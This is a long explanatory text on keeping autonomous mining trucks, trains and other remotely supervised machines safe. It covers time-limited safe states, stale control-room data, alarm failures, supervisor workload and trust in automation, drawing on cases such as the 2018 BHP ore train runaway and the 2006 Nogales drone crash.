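When the ore train that ran away on 5 November 2018 lost a connection, its equipment responded automatically, as an autonomous machine's would. The train had a driver, so autonomy was not to blame for the accident. The fullest account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

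Ordinary train brakes use compressed air, held in a pipe that runs along the train. A drop in pressure applies the brakes on every wagon, so a broken pipe stops the train. BHP had added an electronic system to these brakes. A cable, the trainline, carried power and commands to a battery-backed controller on each wagon. The controllers could apply all the brakes at the same moment, which shortened stopping distances. The pipe stayed full, so the wagons' air tanks could refill during braking.

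The train had 268 loaded wagons and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. At about 3:38 am, it was going downhill at 60 km/h when a connector between two wagons near the front came apart. The controllers behind the break lost contact with the lead locomotive and applied the emergency brakes. Those in front of the break also applied them. The train stopped two minutes later on a 1.5 per cent slope, the steepest on that part of the line.

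The driver, who was alone, called the train controllers in Perth and agreed to start putting on the handbrakes, one on each wagon. Before leaving the cab, the driver should have moved the brake handle to its pneumatic emergency position, which would have emptied the air pipe and applied the ordinary brakes as well. Because the driver did not do this, only the electronic system was holding most of the train, and behind the break it was running on batteries.

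Under the American standard for these brakes, each controller shuts down an hour after it has lost both the power from the cable and the signal from the lead locomotive. This saves the battery when a railway parks or uncouples wagons. When a controller shuts down, its wagon reverts to the air brake, which releases when the brake pipe is full. The pipe was still full, so the brakes released. The batteries could probably have lasted much longer, but the timer had shut the controllers down.

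The hour ended at 4:38 am, when the driver had reached roughly the 110th wagon after 45 minutes of climbing along steep ballast in the dark. At that pace, one person would have needed about 110 minutes to apply the handbrakes on the whole train. A maintenance gang had arrived at 4:22 to help, but it put handbrakes on an empty train on the next track by mistake. Even if the gang had gone to the right train and worked from the other end at the driver's pace, many wagons would still have been left when the brakes released.

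The driver heard air escaping, and the train lurched forward. The automatic train protection system, an on-board back-up, detected the movement and requested the brakes, but it could send its request only to the electronic system. The wagons in front of the break already had their brakes on, and the cable could not carry the command to the rest. The protection system had no valve to empty the pipe. If BHP had been running the train on ordinary air brakes, the same request would have emptied the pipe. The protection system repeated its request when the train passed a red signal and again when it went too fast, but neither request had any effect.

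Another device stops a train if its driver does not respond. It was inactive because the driver had applied the locomotive brake and put the controls in neutral, which was the correct way to protect people working beside the train.

The train reached 162 km/h and went over a level crossing at about 128 km/h. The controllers in Perth told the drivers of three other trains to stop, get out and move to a safe place, then set the points to derail the runaway train. It derailed at 144 km/h after running about 91 km. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and two kilometres of track, but injured nobody.

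BHP had seen the problem 19 months earlier. In March 2017, another loaded train lost its trainline connection a few kilometres away, and its driver also left the air pipe full, but the train did not roll. The next day, maintenance staff deliberately disconnected the cable and watched the brakes release. The supplier told them about the 60-minute limit and agreed that drivers had to empty the pipe. BHP added this step to its instructions in April 2017, but it did not add this kind of failure to its risk assessment for runaways or check whether drivers were following the step.

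Other drivers had made the same mistake before the accident, according to ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). BHP dismissed the driver, but its defence against a runaway had come to depend on one person remembering to move a handle in the middle of the night. BHP had not clearly explained to drivers why the step mattered, according to ATSB's *Operating instructions*. The instructions now explain it, and drivers must complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab.

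The investigators also found that BHP had introduced the electronic brakes and modified the protection system mostly as separate projects, without fully examining how they would behave together after a fault. The connector that came apart was one of 12 of a new type that BHP was trying out because faults in the old ones kept stopping trains. BHP's assessment for the trial had considered that a new connector might fail and cut communication, but rated the consequence as a financial loss from delays, which was reasonable only if a stopped train would stay stopped.

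### How long a safe state lasts

A machine's safe state may last only a limited time. For each machine, the operating company should record what keeps it safe, how long that lasts with both the link and outside power gone, and what happens when it ends. The company should then compare that time with how long people need to secure the machine by more permanent means. On the BHP train, the brakes would hold for 60 minutes, but one person needed nearly two hours to secure it that way.

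Emptying the pipe would have given the driver only limited extra time, because the air brake holds only while the tanks on the wagons keep enough pressure. The handbrakes were the permanent measure. A haul truck is usually in a better position because, on many models, springs apply the parking brake and hydraulic pressure holds it off, so losing pressure applies the brake. An anchored ship is safe only until the weather gets worse, and a reactor on emergency cooling only until the water runs out.

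If a safe state has a time limit, the control room should have a countdown and an alarm that leaves enough time to act. It would be better still if the machine switched itself to a longer-lasting safe state before the limit. On a train like BHP's, the protection system could empty the air pipe well before the hour was up. The train would then take longer to restart, and BHP had adopted the electronic brakes partly to run more trains, but nobody would have to remember to act.

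### The truck at Centinela

The fall of a driverless truck at Centinela at about 7:15 am on 12 November 2026 raises the same questions, though nobody has yet established what the truck did. Sernageomin, Chile's mining regulator, confirmed the accident. The truck was reportedly a Caterpillar with the fleet number 207. According to the reports, its link was interrupted before it fell, but Diario El Zonda noted that no one has established that the interruption caused the fall.

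BioBioChile's *Camión autónomo se desbarranca tras perder comunicación en rajo de Minera Centinela* (2026) and Bejarano's *Camión autónomo se desbarranca en Minera Centinela tras perder comunicación durante operación* (2026) both say in their headlines that the truck fell "after losing communication", which many readers will take to mean that the lost connection caused the fall. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* says that without a signal the remote operator could no longer steer the truck or apply its emergency brakes, but it also says that nobody has established a cause. Its explanation is doubtful because autonomous haul trucks normally steer themselves and should brake without a command.

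Several other explanations fit the reported order of events. An electrical fault could have disabled the radio and the steering at the same time. The truck could have begun to stop as designed and then slid, or had too little road left to stop. The edge of the road could have given way just after an unrelated gap in the signal. The truck's records might settle the matter if they show when the last heartbeat arrived, when the brakes came on and whether the steering still worked.

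According to Bejarano, the company closed off the area and began an on-site assessment. No later finding by Sernageomin appears to be public. Until one is released, the accident is a good reason for other mines to test what their trucks do when the link fails on a slope, but it is not evidence that losing the link causes trucks to go over edges.

### Cutting the link on purpose

The only convincing way to check these decisions is to cut the link and watch what the machine does. The tests should start where a failure would do no harm and finish in the worst conditions the machine operates in.

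1. With the truck parked, freeze its control program and check that the watchdog applies the brakes.
2. In an empty, level area, cut the link at low speed and then at full speed. Measure the distance from the last valid message to standstill and compare it with the formula. Cut each direction separately, and also delay the messages instead of blocking them, to check that the truck rejects old ones.
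3. Repeat the test on the steepest ramp with a full load and the poorest surface on which the mine allows trucks to run. Begin slowly, keep everyone out and leave plenty of room for the truck to run on.
4. Leave the machine on the slope with the link and outside power off for longer than the batteries last. Secure it by separate means first, such as wheel chocks or handbrakes, and watch the brake pressure. A failure then shows up on a gauge and not as a runaway.
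5. With the link still cut and the machine still secured, trigger each back-up and check that it can apply a brake without help from the system that has failed.

A one-hour test of a BHP train could have ended just before the brakes released. A 61-minute test would have caught the release behind the break in the cable, but not a later failure in front of it, where the controllers still received the locomotive's signal and would have held the brakes on until their batteries ran down. In earlier trials with the cable's power switched off, controllers began to cut out after about 11 hours. The test has to run longer than every limit, including undocumented ones, so a full day is a sensible minimum where people might take hours to reach a machine.

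The operating company should repeat the tests after any change to the brakes, the radio or the software, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure and who must act on it. If safety depends on a person acting after the link fails, the company must include that person in the test, without warning and preferably at night. BHP's staff found the release in one day in 2017, but an unannounced drill could also have shown whether drivers would remember to empty the pipe.

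## Keeping the control room's information about each machine correct

A truck that stops correctly every time somebody cuts its link may still be somewhere other than where the screen shows it when the link is working. The displayed state can drift from the actual state in several ways while messages keep arriving.

Old data can look current. If a truck's positioning unit freezes, its radio may go on sending the last position, and the screen shows the truck standing still. Some systems send a machine's mode only when it changes, so if that message is lost, the screen may show the old mode for hours beside a position that is one second old. The identity can be wrong too. If a technician moves a radio from truck 14 to truck 41 without updating the list that matches radios to trucks, commands for truck 14 go to truck 41. The map can differ from the ground, as it did when the autonomous drill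 approached a manual rig in 2018. Finally, the program that raises alarms can stop, and the screen then looks the same as it does on a quiet shift.

A heartbeat reveals none of these errors. A person has to go and look to find some of them, but old data is easier to deal with because a computer can measure its age.

### How old the information is

The age of information is the time that has passed since a machine produced the newest data the control room has received from it. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the research, write it as

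Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where t is the present time and u(t) is the timestamp on the newest data received. The age grows by one second every second until a message arrives, then drops to the time that message spent on its way.

If a truck sends its position at regular intervals and every message takes equally long to arrive, the control room's latest position is oldest just before the next message arrives, when its age equals the interval plus the delay. With one message a second and a delay of half a second, the position is at most 1.5 seconds old, or 2.5 seconds if one message goes missing.

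The uncertainty about a truck's position is the truck's speed multiplied by the time since it last sent its position. At 50 km/h, this is about 21 metres after 1.5 seconds and about 139 metres after ten seconds. The truck may have braked, so after ten seconds it could be anywhere along those 139 metres. The calculation should use the highest speed the truck could have reached, because it may have sped up since it last sent its speed and position.

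The average age of data can hide long gaps between updates, just as an average rate of message loss can. Yates and colleagues also describe a more useful measure, the fraction of time that the age exceeds a chosen limit. If a mine's operating company needs to know each truck's position to within 30 metres at 50 km/h, the limit is about 2.2 seconds, and the company can track how often each truck's data is older than that.

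### Why sending more often can make the information older

Sending updates more often reduces the problem of old data only up to a point, because a radio channel can carry a limited number of messages. As the machines approach that limit, messages queue, and the control room still receives positions steadily, but they are all out of date.

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser worked out the trade-off for a simple case, in which one machine sends messages at random times, transmission times also vary randomly, and the oldest message always goes first. The average age is

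Δ = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of messages the channel can send per second and ρ is the load, meaning the rate at which messages enter the queue divided by μ. The term 1/ρ is large when the machine seldom sends anything. The last term grows without limit as the load approaches 100 per cent. The average age is lowest at a load of about 53 per cent, when the channel stands idle almost half the time. A network engineer who wanted to deliver as many messages as possible would push the load towards 100 per cent, and one who wanted each message to arrive quickly would push it towards zero.

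The table applies the formula to a channel that can send ten messages per second. The last column uses another formula from the survey, for a system in which a new message replaces any older one still waiting.

| Load | Messages per second | Average age, oldest first | Distance travelled in that time at 50 km/h | Average age if new messages replace waiting ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 s | 15 m | 1.1 s |
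| 53% | 5.3 | 0.35 s | 5 m | 0.31 s |
| 80% | 8.0 | 0.55 s | 8 m | 0.26 s |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.0 s | 28 m | 0.24 s |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 s | 139 m | 0.24 s |

Replacing old messages with newer ones removes most of the harm of sending too often, since nobody needs a truck's previous position once a newer one is ready. But *The Age of Information* (Yates and Kaul, 2016) assumes that the newest message contains everything the control room needs to know about the sender's state. That may be true of positions, but a newer position must not replace an alarm or a record of a mode change, so those messages need a separate queue.

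A mine shouldn't adopt 53 per cent as a target, because the optimum depends on how the machines send and whether they share a channel. If a machine sends at regular intervals instead of at random, the survey's formulas give an optimum of about 52 per cent and an average age about a third lower. Sharing a channel changes the optimum much more. For 25 trucks with equal shares of the traffic and the oldest message sent first, the formula in Yates and Kaul gives the lowest age at a total load of about 85 per cent. Each truck contributes so little traffic that the long gaps between its messages matter more than the queue. Its data is about ten times older, on average, than that of a truck with the channel to itself.

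Real networks can behave differently from the theory. In tests with a server on the internet, Barakat, Keates and colleagues found that the peak age was twice as high when they sent each message only after the previous one had arrived as when they sent continuously. Engineers widely consider the first policy best for freshness, but it probably did worse here because the sender sat idle while each message and its receipt travelled. The operating company should therefore try several sending rates on its own network, with the whole fleet running, and measure the age at each.

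The best update rate also depends on what people do with the information. In *Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information*, Ferguson and Kleinrock (2023) weigh the poor decisions that stale information causes against the resources each update uses. By that reasoning, a truck moving near people should get a larger share of the channel than a parked one.

### Designing the display

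The following steps let a supervisor see when a value is old or doubtful. They also prevent a command from counting as done when it has only been sent.

1. The machine puts a time on each value when it measures it. A time added by the server shows only when the message arrived, so a position that had waited eight seconds in a queue would look new. The clocks must agree, and a message that appears to come from the future should raise an alarm, because one of them is wrong.
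2. The designers give each value an expiry age, based on the error people can tolerate. For a position, this is the tolerable distance divided by the truck's top speed. The level in a slowly filling tank can be much older. The machine also repeats its mode at regular intervals, so that one lost message cannot leave the wrong mode on the screen.
3. The system marks every value as good, uncertain or bad. A good value is recent, physically possible and consistent with other readings. A value is uncertain if it comes from a sensor with a poor signal or if a person typed it in, and bad if it has expired or failed a check. Anything calculated from several values takes the worst mark among them.
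4. The screen blanks or flags expired values. A pressure reading can go blank, and an old mode should change to "unknown". A truck's icon should not disappear, because people may take an empty road for a clear one. It can turn grey inside a shaded stretch of road that grows at the truck's top speed.
5. The system confirms each command by its observed effect. It shows "sent" when the command leaves, "received" when the machine acknowledges it, and "done" only when a sensor has measured the result. After a stop command, that means a wheel speed of zero and a position that no longer changes. For a valve, it means a switch on the valve itself or a change in the flow.
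6. Before a restart or an override, the supervisor confirms the machine's identity by a second route. One of the field crew can read out the number painted on the truck, or watch for its lights while the supervisor flashes them. Looking up the same database twice is no check at all. An override allegedly went to the wrong train on Rio Tinto's railway, which is the kind of mistake this step should catch.

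The program that draws the screen must check the age of the data itself. If only the server checks it, a frozen screen can keep showing yesterday's data as good. A ticking clock on every screen, run by the same program, lets people see when the screen has frozen.

Supervisors will also soon stop noticing marks that appear too often, for example if every truck turns grey for two seconds each time it passes the crusher. As with timeouts, it is safer to improve coverage or lower the speed limit at the crusher than to accept older data across the whole site.

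### A junction missing from the ground

None of these marks would have prevented the collision in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, because the control system was working from a plan that people had released for use. Autonomous trucks were hauling waste at an open pit mine on a night shift when a supervisor directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to stand under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked the intersection on the ground or told other drivers what it was for.

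The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know that the truck was about to turn. On realising this, the driver tried to get out of the way but hit the truck. The truck had detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. The driver suffered minor injuries.

The cart had a screen for following the truck's intended path, so the driver had access to the information that could have prevented the collision. WorkSafe WA lists the driver's incomplete awareness of that path as a contributory cause, alongside inadequate procedures for changing roads in the control system. The procedures seem more important, because a small screen offers little protection to someone who is driving at night on a road with no visible junction and has no particular reason to look at it just then.

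A mine can prevent this error by making it one step to draw a road on the map and a separate step to release it to trucks. A planner may draw a new intersection at any time, but the control system should not send trucks through it until a field crew member has driven there, checked the signs and banks against the map, and entered a confirmation. The supervisor then announces the change by radio and waits for each driver in the area to acknowledge it. Any later edit to that part of the map should cancel the release.

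### The lever at Nogales

Operators also get information about a machine from its levers and switches, because they tend to assume that the machine is doing what the controls are set to. On 25 April 2006 this assumption led to the crash of a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its *Brief of Accident* (2007) and made proposals in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

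The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the pilot's console, pushing one lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed it. On the camera operator's console, the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris and was usually left in the middle.

Shortly after the pilot took over at 3 am for a second turn at the controls, the flying console froze. The checklist required him to set the camera console's levers to match the flying console's before he switched control to the camera console. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. As soon as the camera console took control, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

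The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but could not see why. Engine data normally appeared on the pilot's main display, but not on the camera console's, because the person working the camera had no use for it. Another display showed engine data, but among several other highlighted warnings in no order of urgency. An alarm sounded, but the system used one tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite connection had dropped. The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen too. He should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

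Instead, the technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its programmed route for a lost link. That route called for a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without an engine. To save its battery, the aircraft had already shut down its satellite connection and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers where it was. It glided out of radio range and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. An instructor had arrived just after the technician switched off the transmitter and noticed that the console's controls were in the wrong positions.

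The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whom the agency had required to be present. Repeated, unresolved console freezes were a contributing factor. The investigators' evidence is also a strong case against the design. In 2004 the crew of a similar Coast Guard aircraft had cut off the fuel while switching positions, but restarted the engine. The pilot at Nogales had 519 hours on an earlier model, which had no such lever to match, and only 27 on this one. His training records include no specific training in switching consoles.

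After the crash, designers proposed blocking a transfer while the levers on the two consoles disagreed. The NTSB could not judge how well this worked, because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. The principle is sound, and a control room can apply it to any change of console. The new console should either be locked out until its settings match the machine's, or adopt the machine's current settings and change nothing until somebody deliberately moves a control. Process engineers call the second arrangement bumpless transfer. The read-back in the handover procedure is also a useful check, but people skip it when they are in a hurry, as the pilot skipped his checklist.

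### Alarms that stop without anyone knowing

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working, and its control room operators did not notice for more than an hour. The Register (2004) reported that the official American and Canadian investigation listed this "silent failure" among the direct causes of a blackout that cut off 50 million people.

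The program stalled shortly after 2:14 pm while handling a single event, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 2:41. A standby server took over with the program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds, and a truck at 50 km/h would cover about 820 metres in that time. The paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading.

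The servers automatically paged the company's computer staff, who started work without telling the control room. At 3:08 they restarted the main server. Their diagnostics showed every process running, and they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody had asked the control room whether alarms were coming through.

At 2:32 a neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy's control room about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, and the person who took the call dismissed the report. Three major lines then touched overgrown trees and failed between 3:05 and 3:41. Callers kept offering information that conflicted with the control room staff's understanding of the grid, but staff trusted their own understanding. Most of the underlying data was still arriving and correct, so they could have checked the lines by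 hand if they had known that the alarms had failed.

The regional coordinator, which was supposed to provide early warning, had a similar problem. It used a program that compared the reported condition of each line with the measured flow of power. That afternoon an analyst switched off the program's automatic five-minute cycle to fix a fault, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. When colleagues restarted the cycle, the program could not reach a solution, because its model still included a line that had failed at 2:02. This kind of comparison is worth copying, because figures that don't agree are a warning that the display is wrong. A mine can compare the loads its shovels record with those its trucks report. If truck 14 reports a full load while the shovel has just filled truck 41, somebody should check which truck is which.

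*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, traces the causes of the blackout to the decisions and failures of people and organisations, including those responsible for cutting back the trees. The frozen program did not cause the blackout by itself, but it left control room staff thinking all was well during the hour in which people might have acted.

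An alarm system needs an end-to-end test. Every few minutes, a simulated truck can lose its link, and the alarm must appear on the supervisor's console. If the alarm does not appear, a separate device with its own power supply sounds a buzzer. Alerts about failing servers should go to the supervisor as well as the computer staff. No repair is complete until the supervisor has seen a test alarm arrive.

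The operating company should also record a loss of alarms as a separate failure. NERC (2021) describes a reporting rule, in force since April 2019, that covers the complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes or more. Read literally, the rule would not cover an alarm program that froze while other data kept arriving.

### Comparing the screen with the machine

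To find out how often the display is wrong, the operating company has to compare it with the machines. An auditor picks machines and times at random, including nights and shift changes. At each of these times, the control system saves a copy of the supervisor's screen. An observer in the field, who has not seen the screen, records the number painted on the machine, its position, the mode on its indicator light and any people or vehicles nearby. For a moving truck, the observer can stay outside the autonomous area and use a camera with an accurate clock to record when the truck passes a surveyed post.

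The company decides beforehand what counts as an error, such as a position more than 30 metres out or any wrong mode. It then reports separate error rates for position, mode, identity and map, because a few wrong modes could go unnoticed in a combined rate that includes hundreds of correct positions. Three errors in 200 observations give a rate of 1.5 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. Even with no errors in 200 observations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

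If auditors choose what to check only from the screen, they will never find a machine or road that is missing from it. Half the checks should therefore start on the ground, where an observer chooses a vehicle, junction or bank of earth and the auditor looks for it on the display. Machines that have just changed mode, restarted or returned from the workshop need extra checks, which the company should report separately so that they do not distort the rate for the whole fleet. When a check finds an error, the supervisor stops the machine or keeps people away from it until the display is right, and the auditor looks for the same error on every other machine that had the same update, repair or map change.

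## Matching attention and trust to what the machines can do

A supervisor with an accurate display can still miss a fault, because one person can watch only so many machines and tends to check those that rarely fail less often. The operating company therefore has to decide how many machines to give each supervisor and find out whether supervisors' trust in each machine matches its reliability.

### A first estimate of the number

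A common starting point comes from research on robots, where Olsen, Goodrich and colleagues called the result "fan-out":

N = NT/IT + 1

NT is the time a machine can work before it needs attention, and IT is the time each intervention takes. If each machine can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, a supervisor can attend to ten other machines while the first one works, for a total of 11.

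Eleven machines is the upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no free time. The 11 interventions take 22 minutes, and by then the first machine needs attention again. The formula also works only if the machines stop in turn, which real machines don't do. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages and the supervisor deals with the machines in the order they stop. The second and third columns come from a standard queueing formula for one repairer looking after several machines.

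| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before the supervisor starts | Wait for the last machine if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 min | 8 min |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 min | 14 min |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 min | 20 min |
| 15 | 96% | 9.1 min | 28 min |

With 11 machines, a stopped machine waits on average more than twice as long as the intervention takes. The supervisor has any idle time only because a machine that is already waiting cannot stop again.

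Real waits would be longer, because these figures assume that the supervisor knows at once which machine has stopped and why. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated one person directing several unmanned aircraft. When they included the time aircraft spent waiting, the number one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting occurred because the person had lost awareness of the situation. A fall of that size would reduce 11 machines to three or four.

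The formula is still useful for checking an existing ratio of trucks to supervisors. For one supervisor to look after 25 trucks with two-minute interventions, each truck must run alone for 48 minutes between interventions. Even then, one of the trucks would need attention every two minutes, which is close to the pace Chirgwin observed in driverless mines.

### When one fault stops ten machines

Suppose a radio mast fails and ten trucks stop together. If the supervisor restarts them one at a time and each restart takes two minutes, the last truck waits 18 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. If each restart takes five minutes, because the field crew must drive to the truck and check around it, that wait is 45 minutes.

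Staffing based on averages doesn't allow for many machines needing help at once. A machine that needs help for 2 minutes in every 22 needs it about 9 per cent of the time. If ten such machines failed independently, the chance of all ten needing help at the same moment would be about one in 26 billion. But machines on one site share masts, servers, map updates and weather, so they can fail together. In one Western Australian case, the failure of a single communications trailer stopped two driverless trucks, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. A shared fault can also cut off some of the supervisor's information just when every crew in the pit is calling on the radio.

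The operating company should therefore set a maximum wait and work out how many people it needs to meet that limit after the largest likely shared failure. If no truck may wait more than five minutes and each takes two minutes to deal with, one person can start on three trucks in time, at zero, two and four minutes, so ten trucks need four people. They don't all have to sit at consoles throughout the shift, but they must be trained, close enough to arrive in time and free to leave what they are doing.

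A company can also reduce the number of urgent cases by making sure that stopped machines can wait safely. A train whose brakes hold for a limited time goes to the front of the queue, followed by any truck that blocks a ramp or an escape route, while a truck parked on level ground can wait for an hour if nobody needs the road. If the company has neither enough people nor machines that can safely wait, it should run fewer machines on each mast or server.

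### Six ships per supervisor

One proposal for autonomous shipping would have each supervisor watch up to six ships on the open sea, where there is little traffic, and spend about ten minutes an hour on each (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*). The formula also gives six ships if each runs alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. This schedule fills the supervisor's hour, so if one ship needs half an hour of help, three inspections are late or do not happen.

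Zhang and colleagues object that people struggle to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively with current screens, so six may be more than a person can take in. Supervisors ashore also can't feel the ship move or look out of its windows, and long periods of watching may bore them.

The interval between inspections is also a problem. Two ships 25 nautical miles apart, each heading toward the other at 15 knots, meet in 50 minutes, so a ship could go from an empty horizon to a collision between two visits. Hourly inspection can catch slow problems, such as an engine that is gradually overheating. For faster ones, the scheme relies on the ship to avoid the danger itself or raise an alarm, and on the supervisor to believe the alarm. Six ships per supervisor might be reasonable for ships that have shown they can do this in quiet water, but dividing an hour into ten minutes per ship doesn't establish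 that.

### Setting the number in practice

A mine can set its own ratio from its records and a cautious trial.

1. Record how long each type of machine runs between interventions and how long each intervention takes. Include nights, rain and shift changes. An intervention starts when the supervisor begins finding out what is wrong and ends when they have picked up their earlier task again.
2. Calculate the ceiling, then lower the number until the average wait is acceptable and the supervisor has spare time. Keeping the busy share below about two thirds would mean eight machines in the example, not 11.
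3. Work out the longest wait after a shared failure and arrange extra people, or reduce the number again.
4. Start with few machines and add one at a time. At one mine with semi-autonomous dozers, supervisors trained on two before working up to four, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues.
5. Write down what lowers the number during a shift, such as heavy rain or a trainee at the console, and who may order the change. Otherwise a tired supervisor has to argue for help in the middle of a problem.

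A person may be able to manage more machines for an hour than for a whole shift. At Northparkes, one person could control four underground loaders, but the crews found the mental effort too tiring and settled on three.

Interviews help identify work that the machine logs omit. Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a driverless mine in Western Australia. Employees drove trucks far less, but they still built the digital mine model, cleared objects that trucks had detected and called trucks in to be loaded. They also improvised in situations the designers had not planned for. A ratio based only on stopped trucks would leave out much of this work.

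One supervisor quoted in Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the job with a mine where 40 drivers could each think for themselves. Now one person did the thinking for about 25 trucks, and "it doesn't stop; it's relentless". The supervisors Chirgwin interviewed also had to write reports by hand on events that the fleet system could record. Abolishing those reports would be a cheap way to free some of their attention before hiring more staff.

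Neither interviews nor instruments can yet establish the right ratio of machines to supervisors. People interviewed at one mine may be describing a bad month or a bad roster. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) cites a 2025 review that found no reliable method for assessing mental workload across different workplaces. Questionnaires interrupt the job or rely on memory, and error rates can rise for reasons other than workload. Until there is a better instrument, missed faults and slow responses are the most useful evidence that a supervisor has too many machines.

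### Why people stop noticing

People watching for rare events begin to miss them within half an hour, as the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in Britain in the 1940s. His observers watched a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25 per cent in each later half hour. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented most of the decline. This is a good reason to insist on breaks, which some of the supervisors Chirgwin observed did not get.

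Rarity itself also makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the pictures did. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its remaining faults harder to notice.

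These experiments resemble watching six ships at night more than running a busy driverless mine. A mine supervisor is usually already attending to something else, as the trainee was in the 2019 dozer collision. The most relevant experiment on this problem is in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). In simulated flight tasks, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system handled the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault.

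The automatic system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with constant reliability noticed only about a third of the system's failures, while the others noticed about 82 per cent. When the volunteers had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they noticed nearly all the failures. The combination of steady performance and competing work had led people to stop checking.

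Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because someone who divides attention sensibly among several things will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. To show complacency, an investigator must establish how often an ideal observer would have looked and show that the person looked less often. The objection is fair, and it applies to control rooms. If a supervisor checks each of 25 trucks every three minutes, they may miss a problem that lasts one minute without having neglected anything.

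### Relying too much and too little

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names the main ways people get reliance on machines wrong. "Misuse" is relying on a machine that is not reliable enough, and "disuse" is ignoring or switching off a machine that would have helped. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without considering what it leaves for people to do. An example would be giving a supervisor five more trucks because the screen has room for them.

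Their article is a review, as is *Trust in Automation* by Lee and See (2004), which describes how trust should match a machine's capability. A person may have the right amount of trust on average and still trust the machine too much or too little in particular situations. Trust should change when the machine's capability changes, and it should differ between parts of the machine that differ in capability. A supervisor might rightly trust a truck to stay in its lane on a dry road, trust it less after rain, and not trust it at all to spot a soft edge that its sensors cannot detect.

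Much of the evidence on how trust leads to reliance comes from Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the pumps themselves or leave them to the automatic system, and the experimenters introduced faults. Trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted their own skill. A supervisor who keeps overriding a good machine may therefore be overconfident in their own judgement rather than distrustful of the machine. Showing that supervisor the machine's success rate would not help much unless they also saw their own.

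Training people to trust automation correctly doesn't remove the trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had been using more of it tended to perform worse, and they knew less about the situation. These losses were most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

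The researchers summarised results by their statistical significance, so the analysis is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also leaves open whether the effect occurs among trained staff. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed control-room staff in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, which did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not been a proper test. The dispute matters to mines because their supervisors have more experience than laboratory volunteers but may seldom practise taking over. It would be sensible for mines to keep the automation and have supervisors rehearse for its failures.

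Newer studies have not settled the question. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots, then asked them why they had looked from one to the other. Participants shared some patterns but differed in others, so one screen layout may not suit everybody. However, watching two robots on video is very different from running 25 trucks. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and report that explaining a machine's decisions improves people's understanding more consistently than their trust. They also cite a criticism that most guidelines on trust and transparency rely on subjective experience rather than empirical testing.

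### Why people learn to ignore alarms

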